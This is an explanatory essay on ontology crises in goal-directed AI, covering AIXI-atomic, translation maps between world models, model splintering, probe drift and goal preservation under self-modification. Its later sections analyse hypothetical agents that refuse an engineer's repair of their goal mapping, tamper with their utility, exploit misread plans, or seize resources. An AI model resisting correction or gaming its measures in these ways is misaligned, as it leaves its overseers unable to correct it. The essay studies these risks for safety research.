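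Nobody can look inside an arbitrary program and count the diamonds it represents. So Arbital describes a variant, AIXI-atomic, that considers only simulated universes of classical atoms, as physicists pictured them before they knew about nuclei. Each carbon atom is represented as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts type-6 objects that are bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects. To isolate the problem of ontology, Arbital also assumes some unrealistic conveniences, including vast computing power and a known rule for turning simulated light into webcam data.

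Then the agent sees the results of quantum experiments. It can't conclude that atoms consist of smaller particles, because none of its hypotheses contain smaller particles. But a universe of classical atoms can contain a computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. According to Arbital, this will probably become the agent's simplest explanation.

Suppose, for example, that describing the computer and its program takes 10,000 bits, and patching the classical laws to fit each new experiment takes 100 bits. Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's starting probability. After 50 experiments the patches take 5,000 bits, so the patched classical laws are still more probable. After 200 experiments they take 20,000 bits, and the computer is more probable by a factor of 2 to the power of 10,000. The agent is reasoning correctly, but from a set of hypotheses that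 leaves out the truth.

As a result, the agent tries to maximise diamond in the outer universe where it thinks the computer is. It places no value on a diamond in its own laboratory, because it thinks that diamond is a pattern in the computer's memory. According to Arbital, it isn't obvious what such an agent would do.

### Why disbelief and indifference look the same

AIXI-atomic gives zero probability to universes made of quarks. Arbital points out that it would behave identically if it believed in those universes but gave them all the same utility. Let q be the probability that the universe is made of quarks, and k the utility of every such universe. The score of an action a is then:

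score(a) = q · k + (1 − q) · Σ P(w | a) · U(w)

The sum runs over the atomic universes w, and P(w | a) is the probability of w given action a and an atomic universe. The agent can't change which physics is true, so q is the same for every action. Every score therefore includes the same constant, q · k, and the rest of each score is multiplied by the same factor, (1 − q). As long as q is below 1, the ranking of actions is the same as if q were 0.

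Suppose q is 0.999999 and k is 0. An action that would make ten diamonds in an atomic universe scores 0.00001, and one that would make five scores 0.000005. The agent chooses the first action, although it is almost certain that the ten diamonds will never exist. This is why Arbital describes AIXI-atomic as caring only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon.

The same equivalence came up in a LessWrong discussion. *AI indifference through utility manipulation* proposed adjusting an AI's utilities so that it wouldn't bother to disarm explosives meant to destroy it. A commenter noticed that setting the AI's probability of a detonation to zero would have the same effect. The proposer agreed but preferred to leave the AI's beliefs alone, because an AI with a false prior might see something happen that it thought impossible, or might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs. This is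 an argument for having two models, since AIXI-atomic has to believe something false to keep its goal, whereas an agent with an unrestricted O1 could have the same odd preferences and still know what kind of universe it lives in.

### Would an unrestricted second model cure the fault?

AIXI-atomic uses its only model for both forecasting and scoring. Suppose it gets a second model that may contain quarks and quantum fields. It can now predict laboratory results without assuming that a hidden computer produces them. Whether it also makes diamonds depends on how it connects the two models.

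If the agent keeps planning in O0, the new model, O1, has no effect. If it uses O0 to interpret the sensor readings that O1 predicts, the fault returns, because those readings come from a quantum world and the best explanation for them in O0 is still the atomic computer.

Only a translation φ between the two models can help. If φ matches a type-6 object with a nucleus of six protons, the agent makes real diamonds, but then φ contains the whole solution to the problem. Arbital calls this problem "utility rebinding" and reports that there are no candidate formulas for it. However, de Blanc's method for finding φ is a candidate, though only for tiny models.

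A badly chosen φ could even bring the computer back. A computer that simulates quantum physics reproduces everything O1 predicts, so a method that looks only for a match in predictions might match each state of O1 with a state of the computer. De Blanc's method partly guards against this by also checking the match in the other direction. It would penalise such a φ because an ordinary block of atomic diamond, translated into O1 and back, would return as a computer. His corridor is far too small to contain a computer, so it can't show whether the penalty would be big enough.

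The second model therefore corrects the agent's beliefs and moves the fault in its goal into the translation φ. This conclusion follows from how the procedures work, not from experiments. The change is still an improvement, because a designer has a better chance of repairing a translation than an agent convinced that it lives inside a computer.

### Armstrong's grades of danger

Arguments about agents of this kind go back at least to Stuart Armstrong's informal typology of ontology crises, which LessWrong's index dates to October 2011. Armstrong asked how bad things would get if methods like de Blanc's failed, and rated the danger of each outcome by judgement rather than calculation. He thought an AI that could no longer understand the world at all would be harmless, but also very unlikely, since its own deductions had probably caused the crisis. If its utility function became something it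 couldn't influence, he expected it to stop acting, and rated the danger low. He rated a scrambled utility function that the AI could still influence as very dangerous, though people might notice its bizarre goals. His worst case was the old utility function plus a lot of noise, because people would find the change hard to detect. With only a little noise, he rated the danger as high, but lower than in the worst case, because some safety precautions might keep working.

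One commenter objected that the kind of AI Armstrong had in mind can never abandon its ontology, because its designers specify its prior and its utility function in the same terms. When the evidence stops fitting, an AI with an expressive enough ontology builds a model of the evidence inside it, as AIXI-atomic would with its computer. Otherwise the AI becomes more and more confused, as would a heating agent that can think only about rooms and radiators. In both cases its utility function still applies unchanged, but may no longer correspond to reality in the way the designers intended.

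The reply is right about agents with a single fixed ontology, and half of it also applies to agents with two models. Nothing rewrites a two-model agent's utility function, so it isn't scrambled either. But errors in φ have the same effect as noise. If φ is roughly right but wrong in many details, the agent pursues something like its old goal plus a lot of noise, which is the case Armstrong feared most.

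The same commenter doubted that an AI would stop acting just because its utility was very hard to influence, and thought it might gather resources in case it found a way. Another reader imagined an AI that wants only to move a speck of dust on a distant planet, and only if that planet meets some very unlikely condition. It would still take over the universe on the off-chance that the condition holds. Armstrong answered that he had meant values that are impossible to influence, not just difficult. If the telescope agent's O1 leaves even a one-in-a-billion chance that the ether exists, its values are only difficult to influence, and everything it does depends on that chance. Another objection was that parts of an AI, such as the program that manages its memory, might keep acting effectively after its main goals stopped guiding it.

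### If the ancestors were never there

Human goals can also lose their counterparts in a new model. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* argues that people's values depend on latent variables, which people infer rather than observe directly. In his example, an AI asks someone to rank two possible worlds from snapshots. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a little-known country. The snapshots don't show it, so the person ranks the worlds about equally, even though their values are about the genocide itself and they would prefer the world without it. A follow-up to *The Pointers Problem* separates several related problems that readers had been treating as one, including the possibility that a latent variable may have no counterpart in an AI's model or in the physical world.

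One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post described a person who justifies almost everything by whether it makes their ancestors happy, and who believes that the ancestors are still around to be happy or sad. Then the person loses this belief. The participant listed four responses that a real human might be tempted to make, and each depends on a different assumption:

| Response | What it assumes |
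|---|---|
| Drop the values that relied on the ancestors and keep the others | A goal ends when its object turns out not to exist |
| Value all the same things, but not for the ancestors' sake | Those things were worth having anyway, and the ancestors were only the stated reason |
| Value all the same things, with a more abstract idea of making ancestors happy | Something in the new model can take the ancestors' place |
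| Keep most of the values and revise those that ancestor worship had warped | The person has some other standard for telling which values were warped |

Suppose a two-model agent's utility function measures only the ancestors' happiness. The agent can drop the goal if φ maps every state to "no ancestors". It can adopt the abstract version if φ maps, say, a great-grandchild keeping an old family promise to a happy great-grandmother. But it can't go on valuing honesty for its own sake, or work out which values the belief had warped, because its utility function contains no information about honesty. To do either, it would need a record of what the person cared about and why. If it plans in O0 alone, a fifth outcome is possible, in which it keeps leaving food at the graves because in O0 this still makes the ancestors happy.

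Arbital's advice to "rescue the utility function" favours the abstract version. The name comes from "saving the phenomena", the rule that a new scientific theory must still predict the old observations. Astronomers who put the Sun at the centre still had to explain why it appears to rise and set. The analogy is imperfect, because an astronomer who gets the sunrise wrong finds out the next morning, while an agent that rescues the wrong thing makes no false prediction that would reveal the mistake. Heat also had an obvious successor in the motion of particles, whereas a goal about the ancestors could be rescued as a goal about their graves, memories of them or their descendants.

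Another participant thought such cases were rare. In their view, an AI should work out which concepts people have, adjust them in ways people would endorse on reflection, and use the result. Somebody can want more tables even if tables aren't fundamental. Someone replied that this was the right approach, but that in 2018 many people had seemed to think an AI should use its own, better concepts. The disagreement is partly about how AI systems will be built, which the ancestor case can't settle.

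### Does carbon-14 count as carbon?

Some person or method has to decide that φ should class every kind of carbon as carbon, the step that made refinement look harmless earlier. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as carbon-12, but it has two extra neutrons and is radioactive, and half of any quantity turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. Suppose a diamond maximiser can make 100 diamonds out of carbon-12 or 101 of the same size out of carbon-14. O0 can't express the difference between the two kinds of carbon. O1 can, but its predictions don't depend on which kind the agent prefers, so the agent could know every physical fact about carbon and still not know which diamonds to make.

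Arbital suggests two ways to find carbon in a new model, and only one of them includes carbon-14. The first is to look for nuclei with exactly six protons, which carbon-14 has. The second is to look for things made of three kinds of smaller parts, six of each. In a carbon atom those parts are electrons, protons and neutrons, so this excludes carbon-14, which has eight neutrons. Both definitions are plausible, and the choice between them changes what the agent wants.

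Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People used to deal only with whole human minds, and then learned that minds have parts. Chimpanzees have some of those parts, including a smaller frontal cortex, but can't use recursive language. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities has also decided, perhaps without noticing, how much chimpanzees matter.

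In an example from Armstrong, an agent that maximises pleasure over time learns about relativity. Its old model has one kind of time, but in the new one a fast traveller's clock runs slower than a clock at home. At about 87% of the speed of light, 20 years pass for the traveller while 40 pass at home. If the agent counts pleasure by the home clock, it should send happy people off at great speed, because their happiness then lasts twice as long by that clock. If it counts what they experience before some fixed date at home, it should forbid them to move. Armstrong mentioned both outcomes, and both are consistent with maximising pleasure over time.

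O0 contains only one kind of carbon, so by default φ will tend to ignore the distinction between isotopes, and the two-model agent will make the 101 diamonds. This default is also a value judgement, since it amounts to deciding that nothing the agent has learned since O0 can matter for its own sake. That may be acceptable for isotopes but is harder to accept for chimpanzees. One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post doubted that any general method of matching models could be enough, because how to handle the change depends on the agent's preferences.

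A commenter on Arbital's page attributes the whole difficulty to writing the world model by hand, since an AI that had learned its concepts from experience could relearn them. Like the labelled examples suggested in place of an anchor, this works well when the new model replaces the old concepts but helps less when it refines them. If people collected their examples of carbon before they knew about isotopes, the examples don't show whether they would have counted carbon-14, which makes up only about one in a trillion natural carbon atoms.

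Arbital favors having the agent ask its programmers about unclear cases rather than average over the possible meanings. But it notes that the agent has to find the programmers first. If its old model defined them as things made of carbon atoms, it may search a universe of quantum fields and find none. So φ has to work for "programmer" before the agent can ask what to do about "carbon".

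## Do the two models drift apart, and what does that cost?

In a two-model agent, the model that holds the goals, O0, stays fixed while the predictive model, O1, keeps learning, so some drift between them is almost inevitable. Suppose O1 starts as a copy of O0, and both forecast that an open window will cool the living room by 2 degrees in an hour, when it will really cool by 5. As O1 learns this, the gap between the forecasts grows from 0 to 3 degrees, then stops growing because O1's forecast is now correct. So in a fixed set of situations, the gap levels off at the size of O0's errors. Drift continues only if the agent keeps meeting new situations or O1 keeps reorganising its ontology.

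Much of what O1 learns does no harm. The heating agent may discover that air is about 1% argon, which O0 doesn't represent. If small changes in the amount of argon have no noticeable effect on how rooms cool, O0 forecasts warmth as well as before. More generally, the extra detail in O1 changes no forecast that the utility function can score if two conditions hold. First, whenever the translation map φ assigns two states of O1 to the same state of O0, every action must lead from both to the same states of O0 with the same probabilities. Second, O0 must have those probabilities right.

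Damp walls break this condition. Two equally warm rooms are identical in O0, even if one is damp and will cool faster. An agent that plans in O0 will therefore mispredict how fast the damp room cools. It can avoid this error by forecasting in O1, which includes dampness, and then using φ to translate the forecast into warmth.

### Forecasts, translations and situations

The window is a case of forecast drift, where the two models predict different outcomes. This drift hurts an agent that plans in O0. It can also hurt an agent that uses O0 to interpret its sensor readings, if O0 is wrong about what those readings indicate. An agent with a good φ can ignore the drift.

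Translation drift affects φ itself. Suppose φ measures the room's warmth by reading one variable in O1, the average speed of the molecules. After more learning, O1 stores separate averages for the air near the floor and the air near the ceiling, and the variable φ reads now covers only the ceiling. O1 has improved, and neither O0 nor the goal has changed, but the agent now heats the air near the ceiling. φ still returns a number, so no error message appears.

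In situation drift, the agent enters circumstances that O0 was not built for. If the owner buys an electrically heated jacket and is comfortable at 15 degrees, the owner is warm in a cool room for the first time. This can happen even if the agent has learned nothing. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's work gave the example of an image classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs, which learns to distinguish them by colour. It will label a white cat as a dog, even though the classifier itself hasn't changed.

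Armstrong asked why the difference between a changed model and a changed situation mattered, since the same remedies might work for both. The commenter answered that it matters for prevention, because designers can keep an agent out of strange situations by controlling its environment, but can prevent harmful changes to its model only by altering how it learns. The difference also matters for diagnosing errors in a two-model agent, since refitting φ to the latest O1 would correct the ceiling error but not the one about the jacket.

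### Model splintering

Armstrong calls the breakdown of a goal's concepts in a new model or situation "model splintering". He writes a model as M = (F, Q), where F is a set of features, such as the pressure and temperature of a gas, and Q is a probability distribution for some features given others. A longer version adds E, the set of environments in which the model is valid, such as ordinary pressures for the ideal gas model.

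A new model refines an old one if it covers everything the old one covered and is better by some standard, such as accuracy. A map q takes environments in the new model to environments in the old one. A new reward function R* "refactors" the old reward function R if R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every new environment e* that q covers. This has the same form as applying the old utility function after φ. But many reward functions can agree with R on the cases the old model covered and disagree with each other elsewhere. Splintering occurs when several natural candidates for R* disagree by a lot.

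Armstrong's example is an AI that earns a reward when people click a button to say they are happy with an interaction. It later adds a feature for whether they smile. In its training data, people who click nearly always smile, so the reward could be for either. This ambiguity does no harm while clicks and smiles go together. But some people smile and leave before clicking, and some bored people click at random. Once the AI has met enough of these people, it has to determine whether it was supposed to increase clicks or smiles.

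He proposes a measure of how serious such a conflict is. Each candidate reward function r gets a weight:

f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r))

Here d(r, R) is how far r departs from the known rewards on the training data, and c(r) is how complicated r is. Simple candidates that fit the data get the most weight. The measure of splintering is then:

Σ f(r) · m(r) − m(Σ f(r) · r)

The function m gives the highest expected reward that any policy can achieve. The left-hand term uses the best policy for each candidate separately, while the right-hand term uses the single best policy for their weighted mixture.

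Suppose clicks and smiles each have a weight of 0.5, and the AI has three policies. Pestering people to finish the survey scores 1.0 in clicks and 0.2 in smiles. Telling jokes scores 0.2 in clicks and 1.0 in smiles. Being helpful scores 0.7 in both. The best result for each candidate alone is 1.0, so the left-hand term is 1.0. Being helpful is best for the mixture, at 0.7, so the measure is 0.3. If some policy scored 1.0 in both, the measure would be zero, and the AI would gain nothing from learning which reward its designers had meant.

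The measure isn't affected by disagreements that make no difference to action, which is sensible. But it misses any conflict with a reward function that nobody thought to include in the list of candidates. It also requires the agent to work out the best policy for every candidate, and Armstrong doesn't say how high the measure must be for a disagreement to count as serious.

He suggests scoring strange situations by log Q(e), the logarithm of the probability that the original model gives to situation e. An evening with a probability of 1 in 100 scores −4.6, and one with a probability of 1 in a billion scores −20.7. He thinks this is almost certainly too restrictive as it stands. For example, if time is one of the features, every moment after training looks abnormal. He would let some features vary without penalty, but someone has to choose which ones.

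Part of Armstrong's analysis supports keeping the old model. Suppose a robot learns to count red objects in a place where every red object is a cube, and its model contains only colour. It moves to a warehouse where colour and shape are unrelated, and goes on counting red objects. Then it adds shape to its model and still counts red objects. Neither step seems to involve a choice. But if the robot compares its final model directly with the training environment, "count red objects" and "count cubes" fit equally well. Armstrong therefore recommends checking each new model against the original environment rather than the latest restatement of the goal. A two-model agent can do this, provided it has kept a record of the situations O0 came from.

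Learning can also reduce splintering. Suppose an AI is rewarded for enforcing the law and for making people happy, and meets its first case where these conflict. If it later forms a concept of human approval that explains both rewards, the conflict may disappear.

### What wrong forecasts cost

The simulation lemma limits how much forecast drift can change an agent's expected total reward. It comes from reinforcement-learning theory, the study of agents that learn to act from rewards. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives both the traditional form of the lemma and a sharper one. Both forms compare two models with the same states and actions. An agent follows the same policy, a rule for choosing actions, in each model for H steps and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Its expected total reward is V in one model and V̂ in the other.

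Two numbers describe how much the models differ. The first, ε_T, is the largest possible difference between their next-state probabilities from any state, added up over all the next states. Probability that is missing from one state must turn up in another, so an ε_T of 0.02 means that at most 1% of the probability is in the wrong place. The other number, ε_R, is the largest difference between their rewards. The traditional bound is:

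|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R · H + ε_T · H(H − 1)/4

Lobel and Parr's bound is:

|V − V̂| ≤ H − (1 − ε_R) · (2/ε_T) · (1 − (1 − ε_T/2)^H)

The lemma requires the models to share states, so this heating-agent example assumes that φ has already restated O1's forecasts in terms of O0's states. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each hour the room is warm. Here, ε_T is 0.02, and ε_R is 0 because the models assign the same rewards.

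| Hours planned | Traditional bound | Lobel and Parr's bound | Lobel and Parr's bound as a share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 4.4% |
| 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 | 90% |

A 1% error per hour hardly matters overnight, but over six weeks it can make O0's estimate of a policy almost useless. After t hours the two forecasts overlap by at least 0.99^t, which is 90% after 10 hours, 37% after 100 and almost nothing after 1,000. The traditional bound in effect counts misplaced probability again each time more error is added, so it gives a loss of 4,995 hours out of 1,000.

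The sharper bound is exact in a simple case where a warm room stays warm in O1 but has a 1% chance each hour of going cold for good in O0. Drift can also raise the bound for a fixed planning horizon. If ε_T grows from 0.002 to 0.02 as O1 learns, the bound for 100 hours rises from 4.8 to 36.6.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the loss as growing with the square of the effective horizon. This matches the traditional bound, and it also matches the sharper bound while errors are small. Over longer horizons, the sharper bound grows almost linearly, because an agent can't lose more reward than is available.

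These figures compare one policy in two models, but the agent picks the policy that looks best in the wrong model. Lobel and Parr show that the resulting loss is at most twice the bound for a single policy, or 0.88 hours of warmth out of 10 and 73 out of 100. At 1,000 hours the doubled bound exceeds the maximum, so it guarantees nothing. These are all worst cases, and the loss is zero if O0's errors concern a window that nobody opens.

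The lemma needs the models to be close in every state, a demanding requirement for an agent that may go somewhere new. A second version in the *Survey* adds a term for how far the agent's policy strays from the policy that collected the data. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, makes a related criticism of methods that estimate how much a simplified world model leaves out. These methods often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment, so their estimates stop holding as the agent's policy changes. In his example, a delivery robot trained in a warehouse's main corridor finds a shortcut. Its world model has no record of the forklifts there, so it predicts that the shortcut is safe. Delgrange wants robots to update such estimates as they go, but his paper is a research agenda and reports no measurements.

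The lemma can also cover errors in φ. Suppose the agent plans in O1, so its forecasts are as good as they can be, but φ misjudges the reward in every state. If the error is never more than 0.01, the bound is 1% of the maximum reward at any horizon, or 2% after doubling. But ε_R is the largest error in any state. If φ assigns the maximum reward to a single state that deserves none, ε_R is 1 and the agent could lose all of the reward without violating the bound. Whether it does depends on how likely it is to find that state.

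### How search turns rare errors into likely ones

An agent that searches for the best plan is more likely to find such a state than one that acts at random. This was one reason Taylor was pessimistic about translation maps. She wrote that if the map classes even one bad history as good, the AI may choose a plan that leads to it.

Suppose φ misreads 1% of plans as ideal, the errors are independent, and every misread plan outscores every plan that φ reads correctly. An agent that compares N plans and picks the top scorer will choose a misread plan unless φ reads all N correctly, so it goes wrong with probability 1 − 0.99^N. This is 9.6% for 10 plans, 63% for 100, and over 99.99% for 1,000. An agent that picked a plan at random would go wrong 1% of the time, regardless of N.

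This is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy measure to stop tracking its target under strong optimisation. This is also why a little translation drift can matter. If φ misreads 0.1% of plans when new and 1% a year later, the chance that an agent comparing 100 plans chooses a misread one rises from 9.5% to 63%.

The most important assumption is that misread plans get the highest scores. If their scores were no higher on average and no more varied than those of other plans, the winner would be a misread plan only 1% of the time, whatever N is. The assumption is reasonable for errors like the match under the thermometer, which earned a perfect score. The calculation also assumes that φ misreads plans independently. If 1,000 plans are variations on 10 ideas, and φ misreads either all the variations on an idea or none of them, the probability is back to 9.6%.

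Milder errors do less damage. Suppose the plans' true values follow a bell curve, and φ adds to each one an independent error from a bell curve of the same width. Measured in standard deviations of true value, the best-scoring of 10 plans scores about 2.2 above average, and the best-scoring of 1,000 about 4.6. On average, half of each figure is error, so the agent overestimates the winning plan by about 1.1 when it searches 10 plans and 2.3 when it searches 1,000. But the winning plan's true value also rises from about 1.1 to 2.3, so more search gets this agent better plans even as it becomes more overconfident. The danger therefore depends on whether φ's very large errors are more common than truly excellent plans, which we can't tell from an average error rate.

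Longer plans make the forecasts worse and the search larger. With three possible actions an hour, there are 59,049 plans for the next 10 hours. Many will be similar, but an agent doesn't need many independent chances to find an error that occurs in 1% of plans.

### Old probes on retrained networks

Researchers can observe translation drift without building a two-model agent. They often fit a small tool to a neural network's internal activity and keep using it after training the network further. One example is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses this activity to label a request as harmful or harmless, for example. Like φ, it translates the internal states of a changing model into fixed human terms.

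In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base language models, which had learned only to predict text. He applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on the output of a stronger AI. The training set pairs alarming but innocent questions, such as how to kill a Python process, with harmful ones in similar words. The direction that separates harmful from innocent questions rotated by 17 to 35 degrees during further training. But the probes' AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, changed by −0.011 to +0.027. Part of the rotation seems to have been in directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

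The same probes performed much worse on unfamiliar requests. Even with the original base models, their AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.93 on the first set of prompts to between 0.67 and 0.84 on a second set. A threshold that caught 90% of harmful requests in the first set caught only 19% to 34% in the second. So in this experiment, situation drift reduced the probes' performance more than translation drift did.

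Measurements of feature dictionaries show a similar pattern. Feature dictionaries, also called sparse autoencoders, break a network's activity into thousands of features that people can often interpret. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) fitted dictionaries to six base models and tested how well the dictionaries reconstructed activity in the chat versions. Switching from ordinary text to conversations raised the unexplained share of the activity by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%.

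A dictionary can reconstruct a model's activity well even when the roles of its features have changed. Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 features most specific to harmful requests in one base model, then did the same for its chat version. Only 5 features were on both lists. They used each list to approximate the direction in the chat model's activity that makes it refuse such requests. Removing the direction built from the chat model's list cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one built from the base model's list cut it only to about 70%. A φ that relied on the old list would still return answers, but many of its features would no longer be relevant.

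This kind of drift grows with training. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained a small language model further on several separate tasks and compared its activity before and after on a similarity scale where 1 means no change in direction. During training on a logic task, the raw activity in a late layer stayed at 0.96 or above, but the similarity of a frozen dictionary's descriptions of that activity fell from 0.740 after 400 examples to 0.557 after 2,000. In an early layer, the similarity of the descriptions was still 0.874. *DLM-Scope* (2026) also found that depth matters in a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it word by word. Dictionaries from the base model worked well in the instruction-trained version at five of the six depths tested, and less well at the deepest.

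*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tests a closer analogue of a reward predictor. Liu, Lun and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a language model would answer a question correctly. They fitted the probes after 200,000 steps of the model's training and tested them on the final version. The AUC of one design, a small network that reads the model's internal states, fell only from 0.764 to 0.751. The AUC of another, which adjusts the model's own weights, fell from 0.674 to 0.568, where guessing would score 0.5. Liu and colleagues attribute this larger drop to changes in the model's weights that made the adjustments obsolete. If they are right, a φ that reads O1's states should stay accurate longer than one that depends on the details of O1's internal workings.

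Even the better design overestimated how well a damaged model would perform. When Liu and colleagues added strong random noise to a model's weights, the model's average score fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the probe's prediction fell only from 0.52 to 0.46. The probe still ranked questions by difficulty about as well as before. An agent with a φ like this might rank its plans correctly but fail to notice that none of them was good.

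Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gives a reason for caution about refitting an outdated φ on new examples. He studied whether language models can tell German texts written by people from texts written by AI. Probes could separate the two well using the models' internal activity, but the models' own answers often ranked them backwards, and the training that turned base models into assistants made the answers worse on average. Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to one model's training data. Its answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but came out reversed on chat messages, because what distinguished AI writing in the news texts indicated human writing in chats. Training can also repair the link between internal activity and answers. Several base models were bad at judging whether negated statements were true, although probes could read the truth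 almost perfectly, and assistant training fixed their answers.

Each of these tools reads one property or describes a network's activity. Unlike a model that holds an agent's goals, none of them represents how the world works or what is worth having in it. The networks also changed only through more training of a familiar kind, which is a much smaller change than learning that something in the old world model, such as the ether, doesn't exist. Most importantly, no agent in these experiments was choosing its actions to get a high score from an old probe. The results are averages over prompts that people had collected, and a probe can keep an excellent average while badly misjudging the rare prompt that an agent searching for high scores would find.

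## Would a capable agent keep its two models apart?

An agent that can edit its own code could end the separation. It could restate its goal in the terms of O1 and delete O0, or swap the goal for an easier one. Designers can forbid both, but the rule holds only while the agent can't get around it or doesn't want to. Whether the separation lasts therefore depends largely on whether the design has reflective stability, which means that an agent built this way, and able to change itself, would choose to stay this way.

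### Judging a change by present goals

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to protect its goals, because it is more likely to reach them if its future versions still pursue them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument and found that it holds for only some agents. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other picks the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. The utility function gives a score between 0 and 1 to the agent's history of actions and observations so far, and later scores count for less.

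Suppose a heating agent finds a command that would set its utility to 1 whatever happens. (Everitt and colleagues use a chess program that finds such a command through a bug in its text interface.) If the agent leaves its goal alone, the room will be warm 90% of the time. If it runs the command, it will stop bothering with the radiator, and the room will be warm 20% of the time. Each hour counts 90% as much as the hour before, so a room that was always warm would score 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. These numbers are invented, but the three kinds of agent come from the paper:

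| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | What it expects of its own future actions | Score for leaving the goal alone | Score for running the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Makes no difference to the result | 9 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its current one | It will act as it does now | 9 | 9 |
| Realistic | Its current one | It will act on its new goal | 9 | 2 |

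The hedonistic agent runs the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent can do no better than to give itself a utility function that always returns 1. The ignorant agent doesn't foresee that the command would change its behaviour, so it is indifferent and may run the command by accident, while the realistic agent refuses to run it.

The proof for realistic agents is short. Suppose the agent is choosing a successor, and one candidate would act worse than the agent itself, by the agent's current utility function, after at least one possible observation. The agent gives every observation some probability, so this candidate's expected score is strictly lower and the agent, which picks the best-scoring option, won't choose it. The same reasoning applies to the successor's choice of its own successor, and so on. Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents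 nearly tautological, because these agents maximise the same quantity that the paper uses to measure performance. They also assume that the agent knows which of its actions will change it and how, and their theorem doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its observations.

### What a two-model agent would protect

The utility functions in the theorem take histories of actions and observations as input, so they contain no ontology that could go out of date. To apply the theorem to a two-model agent, someone has to decide which parts of the agent make up its utility function.

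If the utility function is U combined with today's φ, the agent will protect today's φ, including its mistakes. Consider the agent whose φ had come to measure only the air near the ceiling. An engineer offers to refit φ to cover the whole room. The agent predicts that the ceiling would then be warm 80% of the time instead of 95%. This is a loss according to today's φ, so the agent refuses the repair. Everitt and colleagues note a similar problem with agents meant to learn their values over time. If learning changes the utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

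If the utility function is instead U combined with whatever φ best matches O0 to the current predictive model, the search for φ is part of the goal, so the agent accepts the repair. It also protects O0, because without O0 it would have nothing to match to the predictive model.

The theorem also permits any change that leaves the agent's actions as good as before by its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues count this as an advantage, since it lets an agent speed up its own code. But it also lets an agent committed to today's φ delete O0 and keep a list of translated utilities, as the agent in the corridor could. An agent committed to the best match can keep such a list too, but it needs O0 again whenever O1 changes. So the goal-preservation argument gives an agent a reason to keep its goal, but it gives a reason to keep the two models apart only if that goal already treats O0 as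 the standard for future translations. This conclusion is derived from the definitions and the theorem, and it assumes that the agent is realistic.

### When would the old model accept a new one?

An agent that protects O0 still has to decide which new models to adopt. In an informal proposal from 2015, the agent tests a new model by finding the best map between the old ontology and the new one, in roughly de Blanc's sense, and using it to carry the new model's utilities back to the old states. If the old states keep about the same utilities and the best decision stays the same, the extension is acceptable by the old model's standards.

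The proposal gives the example of a statistical model that predicts students' SAT scores from demographic data, with the goal of minimizing the sum of its squared errors. Adding a variable that reduces this sum improves the model by its original standard. Changing the standard, for instance by adding a penalty for the size of the new variable's coefficient, is an improvement by the original standard only if it also reduces the sum of squared errors.

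The proposal is openly unfinished, with no precise statement or proof, and its two conditions can conflict. If O0 contains the false rule that drawing the curtains heats a room, a better model will change the best decision from drawing the curtains to turning on the heater, even though the value of a warm room hasn't changed. An agent that required its decisions to stay the same would have to reject the better model. A two-model agent should therefore require only that the old states keep their utilities. But that condition is weak, because it doesn't constrain the utilities of states that O0 lacks. Two translations could match on the utility of every room in O0 but differ on the utility of an owner sitting in a cool room in a heated jacket.

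### The price of a second model

An agent may have good reason to keep O0, but *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (April 2026) argues that it would do badly as a result. The essay disputes a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any intelligence can have almost any goal. It accepts that such agents are possible but argues that training, self-modification and competition are unlikely to produce them. Its example is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. As its understanding of physics improves, this AI has to preserve its concept of a paperclip and keep translating between that concept and the new physics. The essay calls this a translation layer and predicts that AIs with one will lose to rivals that pursue power or intelligence directly.

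The essay doesn't estimate how much an agent loses by translating between its two models, and its argument depends on the size of that loss. Suppose translation leaves an agent with 1% fewer resources each year than it would otherwise have had. The loss compounds, like the 1% hourly error in O0's forecasts, so after 100 years the agent will have only 37% as much as an otherwise identical rival. Even a small yearly loss could therefore decide a long enough competition. But if translation uses a fixed amount of resources instead of a fixed share, the loss becomes negligible as the agent grows. And an agent with no rivals can tolerate the loss. The essay argues that even an agent that has beaten everyone has to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its descendants. Those tasks give it a good reason to stay intelligent, but not obviously a reason to give up its goal. One reader also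 objected that ants do very well without much intelligence, so competition may not favour intelligence as consistently as the essay supposes.

This argument is about which agents survive, but an agent wouldn't necessarily choose what helps it survive. A realistic agent might foresee that O0 will slow it down but keep O0 anyway, because a faster successor that didn't care about paperclips wouldn't make any.

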